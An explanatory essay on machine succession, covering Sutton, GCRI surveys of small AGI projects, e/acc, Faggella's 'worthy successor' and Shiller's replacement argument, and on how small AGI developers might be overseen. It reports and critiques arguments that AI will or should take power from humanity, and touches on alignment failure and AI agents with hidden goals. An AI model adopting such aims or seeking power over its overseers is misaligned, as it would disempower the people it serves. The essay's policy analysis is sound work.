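# Oversight of small AGI developers who favor machine succession

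## Machine succession and the small projects that aim at AGI

Machine succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will, or should, take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Some who hold this view build AI themselves. One is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from feedback on its actions. He has described AI as an inevitable step in the development of the universe and has said that people should not resist succession. In 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up, and founded a small company, Oak Lab, with his collaborator Khurram Javed, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*.

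Oak Lab is based in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Nobody has built such an agent. Policymakers still have to decide how much oversight a developer of this size should have, and whether a founder's opinion about humanity's future should affect that decision.

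### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, roughly as a human can. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) contrasts it with narrow AI such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. The survey adds that a system can be general without being very sophisticated. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains. Discussions of AGI often turn into discussions of superintelligence because many writers expect an early AGI system to redesign itself, each version smarter than the last, until it far exceeds human ability. If they are right, the number of people who built the early system may be a poor guide to what it becomes.

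Successionism is the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. It differs from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to change and extend themselves. A successionist may have no interest in changing humans, while a transhumanist may want people to live for centuries or link their brains to computers and still want people to run the world. Some people hold both views, which is one reason the two get confused.

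Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or humanity intend. The difference between the two rarely matters, since most developers at least say they want what is good for people. But if a developer welcomes machine succession, a system could be aligned with that developer and still conflict badly with what most of humanity wants.

Several other terms come from AI development and regulation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout a system's use, with no separate training phase before release. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,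 an interview with the two founders of Oak Lab, Sutton remarks that the phrase used to be unnecessary, because nobody would have thought of learning as something that stops. Companies train most current models once and then release them with their parameters fixed. A compute threshold suits such models, but it is much less obvious how to apply one to a system that never finishes training.

A small independent developer is a start-up, nonprofit, informal group or individual that aims to build AGI and is not part of a large AI company. The category ranges from a hobbyist with a page of code to a start-up with well-known scientists on its staff.

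### Four degrees of commitment

Someone who speaks of machine succession may predict it, accept it, prefer it or pursue it, and evidence of one is not evidence of another.

A person can predict succession without judging whether it would be good. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely recalls that Sam Altman said, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and nobody would take this to mean that Altman wanted it to. Sutton (2026) both predicts succession and welcomes it. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk given on 10 February 2026, Sutton writes that one may see AI as "the inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, and that in this case it "should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton has a separate argument for embracing AI, which the forecast alone doesn't justify,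 since inevitable events can also call for regret or precautions.

Judging by his public statements, Sutton is a successionist in the sense that he finds succession acceptable. His clearest statement dates from July 2023, when he said that "we should not resist succession" while granting that the technology "could displace us from existence". He had already come close to this in a 2015 talk. As Lovely reports it, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and that AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". A listener could take that hypothetical as a provocation, but the 2023 statement is advice about what people should do. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave succession a separate chapter in his 2025 interview with Sutton, so the subject is more than an aside in Sutton's public speaking.

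Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California, who leads Sigma, an academic project to build a complete computer model of the mind, also accepts the possibility of machine succession. In a 2013 interview that Fitzgerald and colleagues quote, he said that he saw no long-term choice but to do what is ethical, although this might mean that humans are "eventually superseded". He sounds reluctant, and treats being superseded as a possible consequence of acting ethically rather than something to look forward to.

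Preferring succession means wanting it more than a future in which humans stay in the lead. The closest example is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise his 2005 position as the suggestion that a world of superior artificial beings may be "worth forming even if legacy humans would be eliminated". Because the wording is theirs and is qualified by "may be", the summary is better as an illustration of a preference for succession than as evidence of what de Garis himself wanted. The preference can also be conditional. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it decide the future in humanity's place. Someone who wants a worthy successor can consistently oppose every AI that falls short of that description.

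The record is thinnest on the pursuit of succession, which means working to bring it about. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), from the Alberta research institute where Sutton was chief scientific advisor, describes the goal he set in April of that year, which was to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". Creating such beings is not the same as replacing humanity with them, and "or become" allows that people themselves might turn into them, which is closer to transhumanism than to succession. Sutton accepts succession and is trying to build a mind that could surpass human minds, but he does not say in these sources that he is building it so that it will succeed us. An observer would have to infer that from the two facts together.

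### The idea up to 2015

The most familiar image of machine succession comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, built by people and destined to outgrow them. The comparison suggests that succession may not be a catastrophe, since parents do not usually regard it as one when their children surpass and outlive them. But the comparison only works if the machines carry forward something their makers value, and it does not address what happens to people who are still alive when the machines take over.

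In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis described a political conflict between "cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and people who want to forbid them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up the word "cosmism" in 2010. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, both men thought that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, and that morally superior beings might advance that good. But Goertzel stressed that "legacy humans" should decide for themselves whether to continue in the new world, whereas de Garis was prepared to contemplate that world without them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took the opposite side in 2013, arguing that people should build AGI only as an expendable tool that benefits its human creators.

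Goertzel leads OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that also aims at AGI. Ideas like his were therefore present in small AGI projects well before large companies made AGI a commercial goal.

The best-known episode was a private conversation in 2015 between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk has told the story many times, including under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI in a federal court in Oakland, California. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page predicted AI would bring utopia, that Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and that Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his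 connections* (Dawn, 2026) also reports Musk's testimony that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

The two versions would place Page at different points on the scale. In one, he expects utopia and dismisses the risks, which makes him an optimist, perhaps a careless one, but he does not say that human extinction would be acceptable. In the fuller version he says extinction would be fine, and so accepts succession in its bleakest form. Only that version supports calling him a successionist, and it consists of Musk's recollection, eleven years later, of what Page said. Lovely attributes similar opinions to Page, including that efforts to protect human consciousness are "sentimental nonsense", but writes that he "reportedly" argued so. Neither source provides Page's own dated words, and he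 should not be labeled a successionist without them.

Musk also had a reason to tell the story, because it supported his claim in court that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google and that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed it. He told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute concerned OpenAI's departure from its original structure, so we cannot infer from the verdict whether the jurors believed Musk about Page.

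The testimony also illustrates the difference between transhumanism and successionism. Roytburg notes that Musk described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-chip company, as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". Joining brains to computers is a clearly transhumanist project, and Musk presents it as a defence against being left behind by machines.

### Counting the projects

Famous people dominate this history, but most people who try to build AGI are not famous. The best attempts to find out who they are come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group that studies threats to civilisation as a whole. Baum (2017) made the first inventory, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and identified 45 active projects. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the inventory with a wider search and found 72,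 which were based or had partners in 37 countries. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so their inventory describes an earlier period of AI. It is still useful for what it shows about small projects and how hard they are to find.

The researchers started their search for candidates with the 2017 list and older technical surveys. They then went through recent issues of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the proceedings of the AGI conferences, and ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. For 2020 they added Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers publish code; and suggestions from readers of the first inventory.

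A candidate then had to meet two conditions. Its team had to describe it as an AGI project or be working on something that counts as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some public activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to a website. This activity did not have to show technical progress, because technical work might be going on in private. The researchers made a separate list of another 39 projects that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little or no work on it. They suspected that some of these used the term to attract attention.

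Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. The researchers warned that if it could, the field would look substantially different from how they had described it. The exclusion looks much more significant now that deep learning underlies large language models.

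They used publicly available information to categorize each project on the list by seven attributes. The attributes that matter most for oversight are size, stated goals and engagement with safety.

The researchers classified projects by size, mainly using the number of full-time staff: about 5 or fewer for a small project, 5 to 15 for small-to-medium, 15 to 30 for medium, 30 to 50 for medium-to-large, and 50 or more for large. They also considered funding, publications and part-time staff, so a project's category could differ from the one for its headcount. Within a large company, they counted only the part that worked on AGI.

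They identified a project's goals only from explicit statements by the project or its team, and gave most weight to statements by its leaders. A company that plainly meant to sell its AGI was not coded as "profit" unless someone there had said that profit was the aim. Only 3 projects received that code, although 45 were at for-profit corporations.

On safety, a project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts, "moderate" if its team acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" if its team argued that the concerns were mistaken. A project that fitted more than one description got the more favourable label. Susaro, a small company led by Richard Loosemore, promised systems with unprecedented built-in safety and counts as active, even though Loosemore called a whole class of AI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent".

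The table gives the main results. The researchers also applied their improved search to 2017 and recoded the old data by the new rules, so readers can separate the effect of the improved search from changes over the three years.

| | Active in 2017, from the 2017 search | Active in 2017, from the 2020 search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| **Size** | | | |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
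| Small to medium | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium to large, or large | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Stated goals** (a project can have several) | | | |
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| None stated | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| **Engagement with safety** | | | |
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
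| No information | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The first two columns both describe 2017. Better searching added 25 projects to the second, of which 15 were small, 9 small to medium, 1 medium and none larger, but the totals changed very little between 2017 and 2020. An observer who relied on the first inventory would have had a nearly complete list of the big projects but missed more than half of the small ones.

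In 2020, 53 of the 72 projects had roughly 15 full-time people or fewer. Some were one person's part-time hobby. DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne had staffs more than a hundred times as large. The 53 also included projects within larger organizations, such as several at universities and the AGI work at Baidu and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, which were classed as small to medium. Of the 72 projects, 39 were based wholly or partly in private corporations, and 7 had no institutional affiliation.

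Half of the projects, 38, offered no public information on safety, though Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that some may have worked on it without publishing anything. A lack of public information is weaker evidence of neglect for a three-person company with a single web page than for a large laboratory. Even so, the researchers thought the data strongly suggested widespread neglect. That seems fair, because a team that takes catastrophe seriously has good reason to mention it.

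Few projects openly dismissed AGI risk, and those dismissals did not amount to a wish for succession. A person can deny that machines will displace us without saying that it would be acceptable if they did. Cerenaut Research, an Australian project, rejected worries about runaway machines, arguing that they distract from harm AI already does to people. Eray Özkural, the founder of a Turkish project called Omega, called AGI risk a "schizophrenic delusion". Suzanne Gildert of the Canadian company Sanctuary AI said she believed "it's better to have more intelligence in the world" and saw no threat to humanity in AGI.

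The researchers drew a policy lesson that supports watching the largest projects, since the gap in size was so wide. They also allowed that the first team to build AGI might be "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky". They did not weigh these points against each other, and their data could not have settled the question, because they measured the projects' size and left their technical ability for later work.

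### Why "transhumanist" does not mean successionist

Of 72 AGI projects in 2020, five were coded as having transhumanist goals, which meant building AGI "to benefit advanced biological and/or mechanical beings, potentially including the AGI itself". This is not even a rough count of the developers who favored machine succession, because a project could fit the definition while aiming to benefit both humans and machines, without wanting to replace anyone.

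The entries for the five show how much the category holds:

- AGI Laboratory, an American company, spoke of "uplifting humanity" through collective superintelligence. It had also studied the ethical treatment of sentient AI systems, and its chief research scientist had founded a transhumanist website. It counted as humanitarian as well, and as active on safety.
- Brain2Bot, a small company in Nevada, wanted machines with "the intuition and emotion of a real living being" that could be companions as well as tools.
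- NDEYSS, a GitHub project with no institution and no stated location, hoped for "an entire race of beings" in virtual spaces and robot bodies. It also hoped to let people copy their minds into machines and so gain digital immortality.
- Sigma, Rosenbloom's academic project, received the code because of his remark about being superseded.
- SingularityNET described itself as "for the People (and the Robots!)" and sought benefits for all people and all life. It had humanitarian, ecological and animal-welfare codes too.

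Only Rosenbloom mentions humanity losing its place, in one sentence of an interview that predates the inventory by seven years. NDEYSS's vision includes a new race of beings, but people would live forever alongside them. Brain2Bot aimed to create friends for humans.

The category can also err in the other direction. The researchers gave OpenCog no goal code, although they noted in its entry that its leader, Goertzel, had advocated cosmism elsewhere. They also left Omega's goals unspecified, although Özkural had co-founded a Facebook group called "Scientific Transhumanism". Yet they did count a project leader's personal statement, Rosenbloom's interview, when coding Sigma, whose goals the 2017 inventory had listed as purely intellectual. They call the coding of goals "especially interpretative" and advise readers to treat these results with less confidence than the rest. They were coding what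 each project's AGI was meant to do, not whether its founder would object to being replaced by it, and a project website is a poor source for the latter. Susaro is one of the few companies that addressed the point directly, promising to advance human and planetary welfare "without making humans redundant".

### Why the true number was probably higher

Fitzgerald and colleagues treat 72 as a lower bound. They used only public information and searched mainly in English, so they could easily have missed a project that published in Chinese or Russian. They also found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence that year and launched their websites later, among them Mindtrace in Britain and Olbrain in India. By analogy, they guessed that about six more projects were active but hidden in 2020. This guess is based on the assumption that projects stayed hidden at the same rate,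 and it excludes any project that never goes public.

However, a project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown activity at any time in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. Uber had already shut down its AI laboratory by the time the inventory appeared. Brain2Bot ran until 2019, and the founder of Astrum, a Canadian start-up, had taken a job elsewhere, which may have left it with no full-time employees. So 72 is a lower bound on the number of projects that existed at some point between 2018 and 2020, but a less certain guide to how many were running on any given day. Turnover would also make such projects harder to supervise, since 12 of the 45 in the first inventory had become inactive by the second.

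Closing a project does not necessarily end its influence, either. Of the 72 projects, 33 had published at least some of their AGI code, which anyone could continue developing.

### Companies founded since

Well-known researchers have since left large laboratories to found companies whose declared aim is superintelligence. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes several of these companies as of the end of January 2026. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024; it had raised $3 billion at a reported valuation of up to $30 billion. David Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, formed Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025 and was still looking for venture capital. Several of his former colleagues had founded Reflection AI, which also says it is pursuing superintelligence.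 The Next Web mentions Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as another researcher who doubts that larger language models are the way forward; he has made a $1 billion bet on systems that learn models of the world. Keen Technologies and Oak Lab belong to the same generation of companies.

A founder can aim at superintelligence without favoring machine succession. According to a person Kahn cites, Silver wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI", which the GCRI researchers would have classified as an intellectual goal. Among the founders named here, only Sutton is quoted accepting succession.

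The newer companies also make it harder to define a small project. In 2020 headcount was a tolerable proxy for resources, and the inventory placed OpenAI among the four largest projects when its backers had pledged $1 billion and Microsoft had invested another $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence has raised more than those two sums combined within two years of its founding, and could plausibly pay for training large enough to exceed a compute threshold. Oak Lab is instead pursuing methods that it says need orders of magnitude less compute and energy than current ones. If it succeeds, it could build a very capable system while staying below the threshold.

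## The case for machine succession and against central control

Sutton gave a compact version of his case in September 2025, near the end of his interview with Patel. It has four premises:

1. No government or organization dominates the world, and people have no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
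4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted the premises and the conclusion, and they spent the rest of the conversation discussing how people should respond.

### Is succession inevitable?

There is no world government, and people disagree about how to run the world. But to show that succession is inevitable, Sutton must also show that governments cannot agree to restrain even this one technology. They have sometimes agreed to restrain others. Under the Montreal Protocol, nearly every country phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. Restraining AI would be much harder, because a country that broke an agreement might gain a great deal. The lack of a central authority makes a lasting halt unlikely,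 but it does not make succession inevitable.

The premise that researchers will one day understand intelligence is the safest of the four, partly because Sutton sets no deadline. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he cited an industry median estimate of 2040 for the arrival of general intelligence and said it could come ten years sooner or twenty years later, according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers might build a superintelligence before anyone understands how it works. That would not undermine the forecast of succession, but it would weaken Sutton's reasons for welcoming it, because he puts a lot of weight on understanding.

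Unless someone can coordinate a stop, it is hard to see why developers would halt at human level. Patel mentioned a small precedent from the game of Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat any human player and its successor, AlphaZero, could beat AlphaGo every time.

The premise about power has the least support. Among humans, intelligence is a poor guide to power, and Sutton remarked that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. Comparing species gives the premise more support, since humans dominate much stronger animals, and a superintelligence might be about as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond them. Sutton's definition of intelligence also supports the premise, because he follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and resources are useful for almost any goal.

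But a system whose goal is to do what people ask could manage enormous resources while people kept authority over them, much as an accountant manages someone else's money. Greater intelligence leads to a transfer of power only if developers cannot build such systems reliably, or if some don't try. Sutton's premise therefore depends on a failure of alignment, which is one of the things oversight is supposed to prevent.

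Sutton also pointed out a difficulty for any AI that tries to become all-powerful. It might send out copies of itself to learn about distant subjects and then absorb what they bring back, but that information could contain viruses or hidden goals. He warned that "you can lose your mind this way". If he is right, succession may lead to many rival machine minds instead of a single dominant one.

The words "augmented humans" make his conclusion easier to defend and much less alarming. It would hold in a world run by our technologically enhanced grandchildren, but also in a world with no people. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects to the term "AI successionism" because it draws attention away from the first kind of future. Torres argues that many people who want posthumans to take over from our species reject AI successionism because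 they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres considers that outlook pro-extinctionist too.

### From forecast to recommendation

Sutton followed his forecast immediately with a recommendation. He said he was only trying to be realistic about where we are and to ask how we should feel about it. In his next answer he said, "I do encourage people to think positively about it." He had gone from forecast to recommendation more bluntly in 2023, when he advised people not to resist succession. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* also quotes that advice.

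Nobody has a duty to prevent an inevitable event, but it might still be bad, and people might still be able to change the form it takes. Sutton granted that succession could turn out well or badly, so his own account implies that people can still influence how it goes.

Sutton had other reasons for optimism. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he would count success as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also welcomes a transition from replication to design. Plants, animals and humans reproduce without understanding how their offspring work, but people who designed a mind would understand it and could change it deliberately, and their AIs could then design further AIs. He counts this as one of four great stages of the universe, in a progression from dust and stars to planets, life and finally designed beings.

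His own research blurs the contrast with reproduction, because the agents he wants would resemble children more than buildings. They would learn by trial and error throughout their lives. Their designers would write the learning rule, but the agents would get their knowledge and habits from experience. A researcher could understand the rule perfectly and still not know what a particular agent had learned.

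Sutton's suggestion that we take "the point of view of the universe" also faces a philosophical objection. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) argues that value does not come from a cosmic vantage point: "it's always value to someone." The universe does not care whether it contains stars or poems, so a stage in its history is not good merely because it comes later or involves more intelligence. This is a serious problem for Sutton's story of four stages, but less of one for a successionist who appeals to the machines' own welfare, because a machine that could enjoy its life would also be someone for whom things could have value.

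Sutton finally suggested that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would not settle much, since Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that, at the time of the Russian Revolution, someone fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good.

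### The objection to central control

Sutton opposes central control because he doubts that anyone has the right or ability to decide the long-term future. He said people have far more control over their own lives and families than over the universe, so they should mostly work toward local goals. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go a particular way, because others will want something different, which will lead to conflict. He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which many parties with different goals work together where they choose to and no one imposes a plan on the rest.

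Sutton also argued for openness in the Yicai interview, saying that sharing knowledge widely spreads its benefits and that openness about advanced research reduces the risk of misuse. He accepted that a company may need to protect some core techniques with patents for a while, but he thought nobody could keep a technical secret forever. Openness lets more people find flaws and prepare defenses, but it also gives the techniques to people who would misuse them. Sutton did not explain why the first effect should be larger.

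Sutton's warning about imposing one's will is harder to confine to governments, because a developer who builds a superintelligence may decide the future for everyone, including people who never heard of the project. Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people" and called this a very important point. If he is sincere, he has a reason to object to any developer, large or small, who would bring about succession without people's consent. He also has to explain how a transition can be both voluntary and inevitable.

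Most people have not agreed to be replaced by machines. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes handing control to an all-powerful AI as extremely unpopular with the general public. Handing over control need not mean replacement, since humans might live on comfortably under the AI's rule, but a public that rejects this milder proposal is unlikely to welcome extinction.

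Some people who accept a handover do not like it. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an AI developer at a large laboratory says of humanity's permanent disempowerment, "It's not my preferred outcome". He sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he thinks nobody can now stop it from arriving. Teslo objects that even the optimistic versions of this future leave little room for human self-determination. A kind and competent machine ruler would not resolve that objection, because people would still have lost the ability to decide things for themselves.

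A successionist can rightly reply that majorities have often been wrong about who deserves moral concern, and a lack of consent does not prove that succession would be bad. But someone can be right about what would be best and still have no authority to impose it on eight billion people, particularly when the change is irreversible.

### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, has a similar distrust of central control but starts from a very different point. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress. In July 2022 he and a pseudonymous co-author, signing as Jezos and bayeslord, explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

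The *Notes* start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter can reorganize itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy. In this view, life does this well because it replicates, and intelligence speeds up the process by finding patterns that help living things obtain resources. States and companies are larger organisms made up of many agents, and capitalism, which directs resources to the useful ones, is a form of intelligence. The *Notes* conclude that people should help this process along, and describe doing so as following the "will of the universe".

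Even if the physics is right, the last step does not follow. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Thermodynamics also gives no reason to go faster, since it determines which changes can happen spontaneously but not how fast they happen. And the Sun disperses far more energy than human civilization does, yet nobody thinks it more valuable for that reason.

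Verdon's case against central control is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the will of the universe. He argues that regulators see only part of a complicated society, rely on simple models of what their interventions will do, and receive information that has degraded on its way up a hierarchy. If the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system suffers. Controllers also tend to suppress the variety that allows a society to adapt, because variety makes their job harder.

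The *Notes* support this last point with a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links a population's rate of improvement to the variance in its fitness. To see why, suppose that firms of type *i* have a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of a market and grow at a fixed rate *f<sub>i</sub>*, and that the average growth rate is *F*. Each share then changes at the rate *p<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*), and the average rises at the rate Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *F*)², which is the variance in growth rates. If all the firms are identical, the variance is zero and competition does not raise the average.

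However, "fitness" here means only growth, so a firm that grows by doing harm counts as improving under the equation. The process also relies on failures shrinking while the rest carry on, which doesn't help if one failure destroys everyone. A thoughtful accelerationist might accept a few rules against irreversible disasters and leave the rest to competition. The argument against central control also applies to machines, because a single superintelligence that ran the world would suppress variety far more thoroughly than any regulator. Verdon's reasoning therefore supports a world of many competing minds.

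The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon identifies himself as a post-humanist who thinks consciousness must move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He recommends working directly on technology that would hasten this. These statements support the view that he accepts succession and wants to bring about a move beyond biology. They do not show that he wants humans to die out, since uploaded human minds would also be non-biological. Vox's description of e/acc as seeking advanced AI "even at the expense of humanity" is Samuel's interpretation.

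Verdon dismisses the worry that our successors might be "zombie" intelligences with no inner life, because he thinks conscious ones would outcompete them. He also supposes that consciousness appears once a mind becomes large and complex enough. But he gives no evidence that consciousness gives machines a competitive advantage. If an unconscious system could do the same work as a conscious one with less energy, by his own theory it would win.

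### The worthy successor

Faggella cares much more than Verdon about what kind of AI comes next. In the notes to an episode with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, he says his interview series explores the posthuman intelligences "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity" (Faggella, *Joscha Bach*). The word "deserve" separates him from Verdon, since winning a competition would not be enough.

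For Faggella, a deserving successor must have moral value as well as great capability. At a symposium he held in 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. On this view, an AI might carry the flame much further and have experiences of bliss, or forms of value, that humans cannot imagine. He also uses the word "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively understands as "the spark of life". In Shapiro's summary, Faggella thinks humans are morally obliged to create a superior species and then yield to it.

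Shapiro used to hold this view and still finds the arguments for it compelling. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's division of life into three stages. In Life 1.0, which includes trees and insects, genes fix nearly everything. Humans belong to Life 2.0 because they can learn and pass on ideas. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware. Shapiro sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, and he is probably right. But even if a machine might be superior, it does not follow that we should make way for it. People do not ordinarily think that a less gifted person should give up their home to a more gifted one.

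Faggella's requirements are also hard to check. Developers can test an AI's capabilities by giving it problems, but they have no comparable test for experience, and an AI trained on human writing can describe joy whether or not it feels any. A developer could therefore build an AI that passes every available test of capability, call it a worthy successor, and be wrong about whether it experiences anything, which matters most. If that AI then replaced us, consciousness would not be passed on.

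This gives Faggella a reason to want oversight before anyone builds a successor. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he thinks there should be the right amount of AI regulation, which commits him to very little. His support for international coordination on AGI commits him to more. If only some superintelligences deserve to inherit the future, someone has to set the standard, examine candidates, and stop developers whose systems fall short, because an uncontrolled race would reward whoever finished first.

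People who would accept machine succession can disagree sharply about government control. Verdon would leave a new technology to the market and warns against over-regulation. Sutton distrusts anyone who wants to direct the future, but insists that change be voluntary. Faggella could support stricter controls than many people who expect humans to stay in charge, because he wants a particular kind of successor and a bad one would ruin the plan.

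### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful argument for succession is in the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). Shiller argues from what we owe to future generations, without appealing to inevitability or the point of view of the universe.

He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to avoid giving them our vices and frailties, such as cruelty, irrational desires and aging.

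Shiller then asks what we owe to people who do not exist yet. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves in a way that harms future generations far more than it benefits us, for example by continuing to warm the climate. They think so even though our choices also affect who will be born, so the people who suffer might not otherwise have existed. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to help them, the Future Beneficence Principle: if we can make future generations much better off without giving up too much ourselves, we should do it, even if our choice changes who they are.

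One might object that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller replies that this distinction does not hold when different choices produce different people. No particular person ends up worse off, so the duty not to harm can only be a duty not to choose the future with less well-being, which is very close to a duty to choose the one with more. He adds that most major policies have both good and bad effects in the distant future, so we would have to reject nearly all of them if only the harms counted.

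Human lives are far from ideal, and they require food, land and energy. If the same resources could support artificial beings whose lives were significantly better, Shiller concludes, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for them. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

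Shiller rules out the use of force against the wishes of living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Under his proposal, humanity could dwindle over several generations while living alongside its artificial descendants. He does not claim that anyone should be barred from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections make life meaningful. He replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolved for survival, and that even perfected humans would use more resources than artificial beings.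 The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more diverse still, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

The argument is hard to reject for someone who accepts its assumptions, but Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat it as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They may doubt that we could create artificial minds, or know that we had done so, which he calls "a very reasonable stance". They may hold that human value is not so easy to replace. Or they may deny that we owe much to future generations, which he regards as extreme.

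Doubt about whether we can tell if a machine is conscious is especially important for any real project. If we cannot tell, replacing humanity means exchanging lives that we know have value for lives that may have none. The assumption that we can easily leave human vices out of machines also looks weaker than it did in 2017, because developers now train large models on huge amounts of human writing that reflects those vices, and do not select the models' character traits one at a time.

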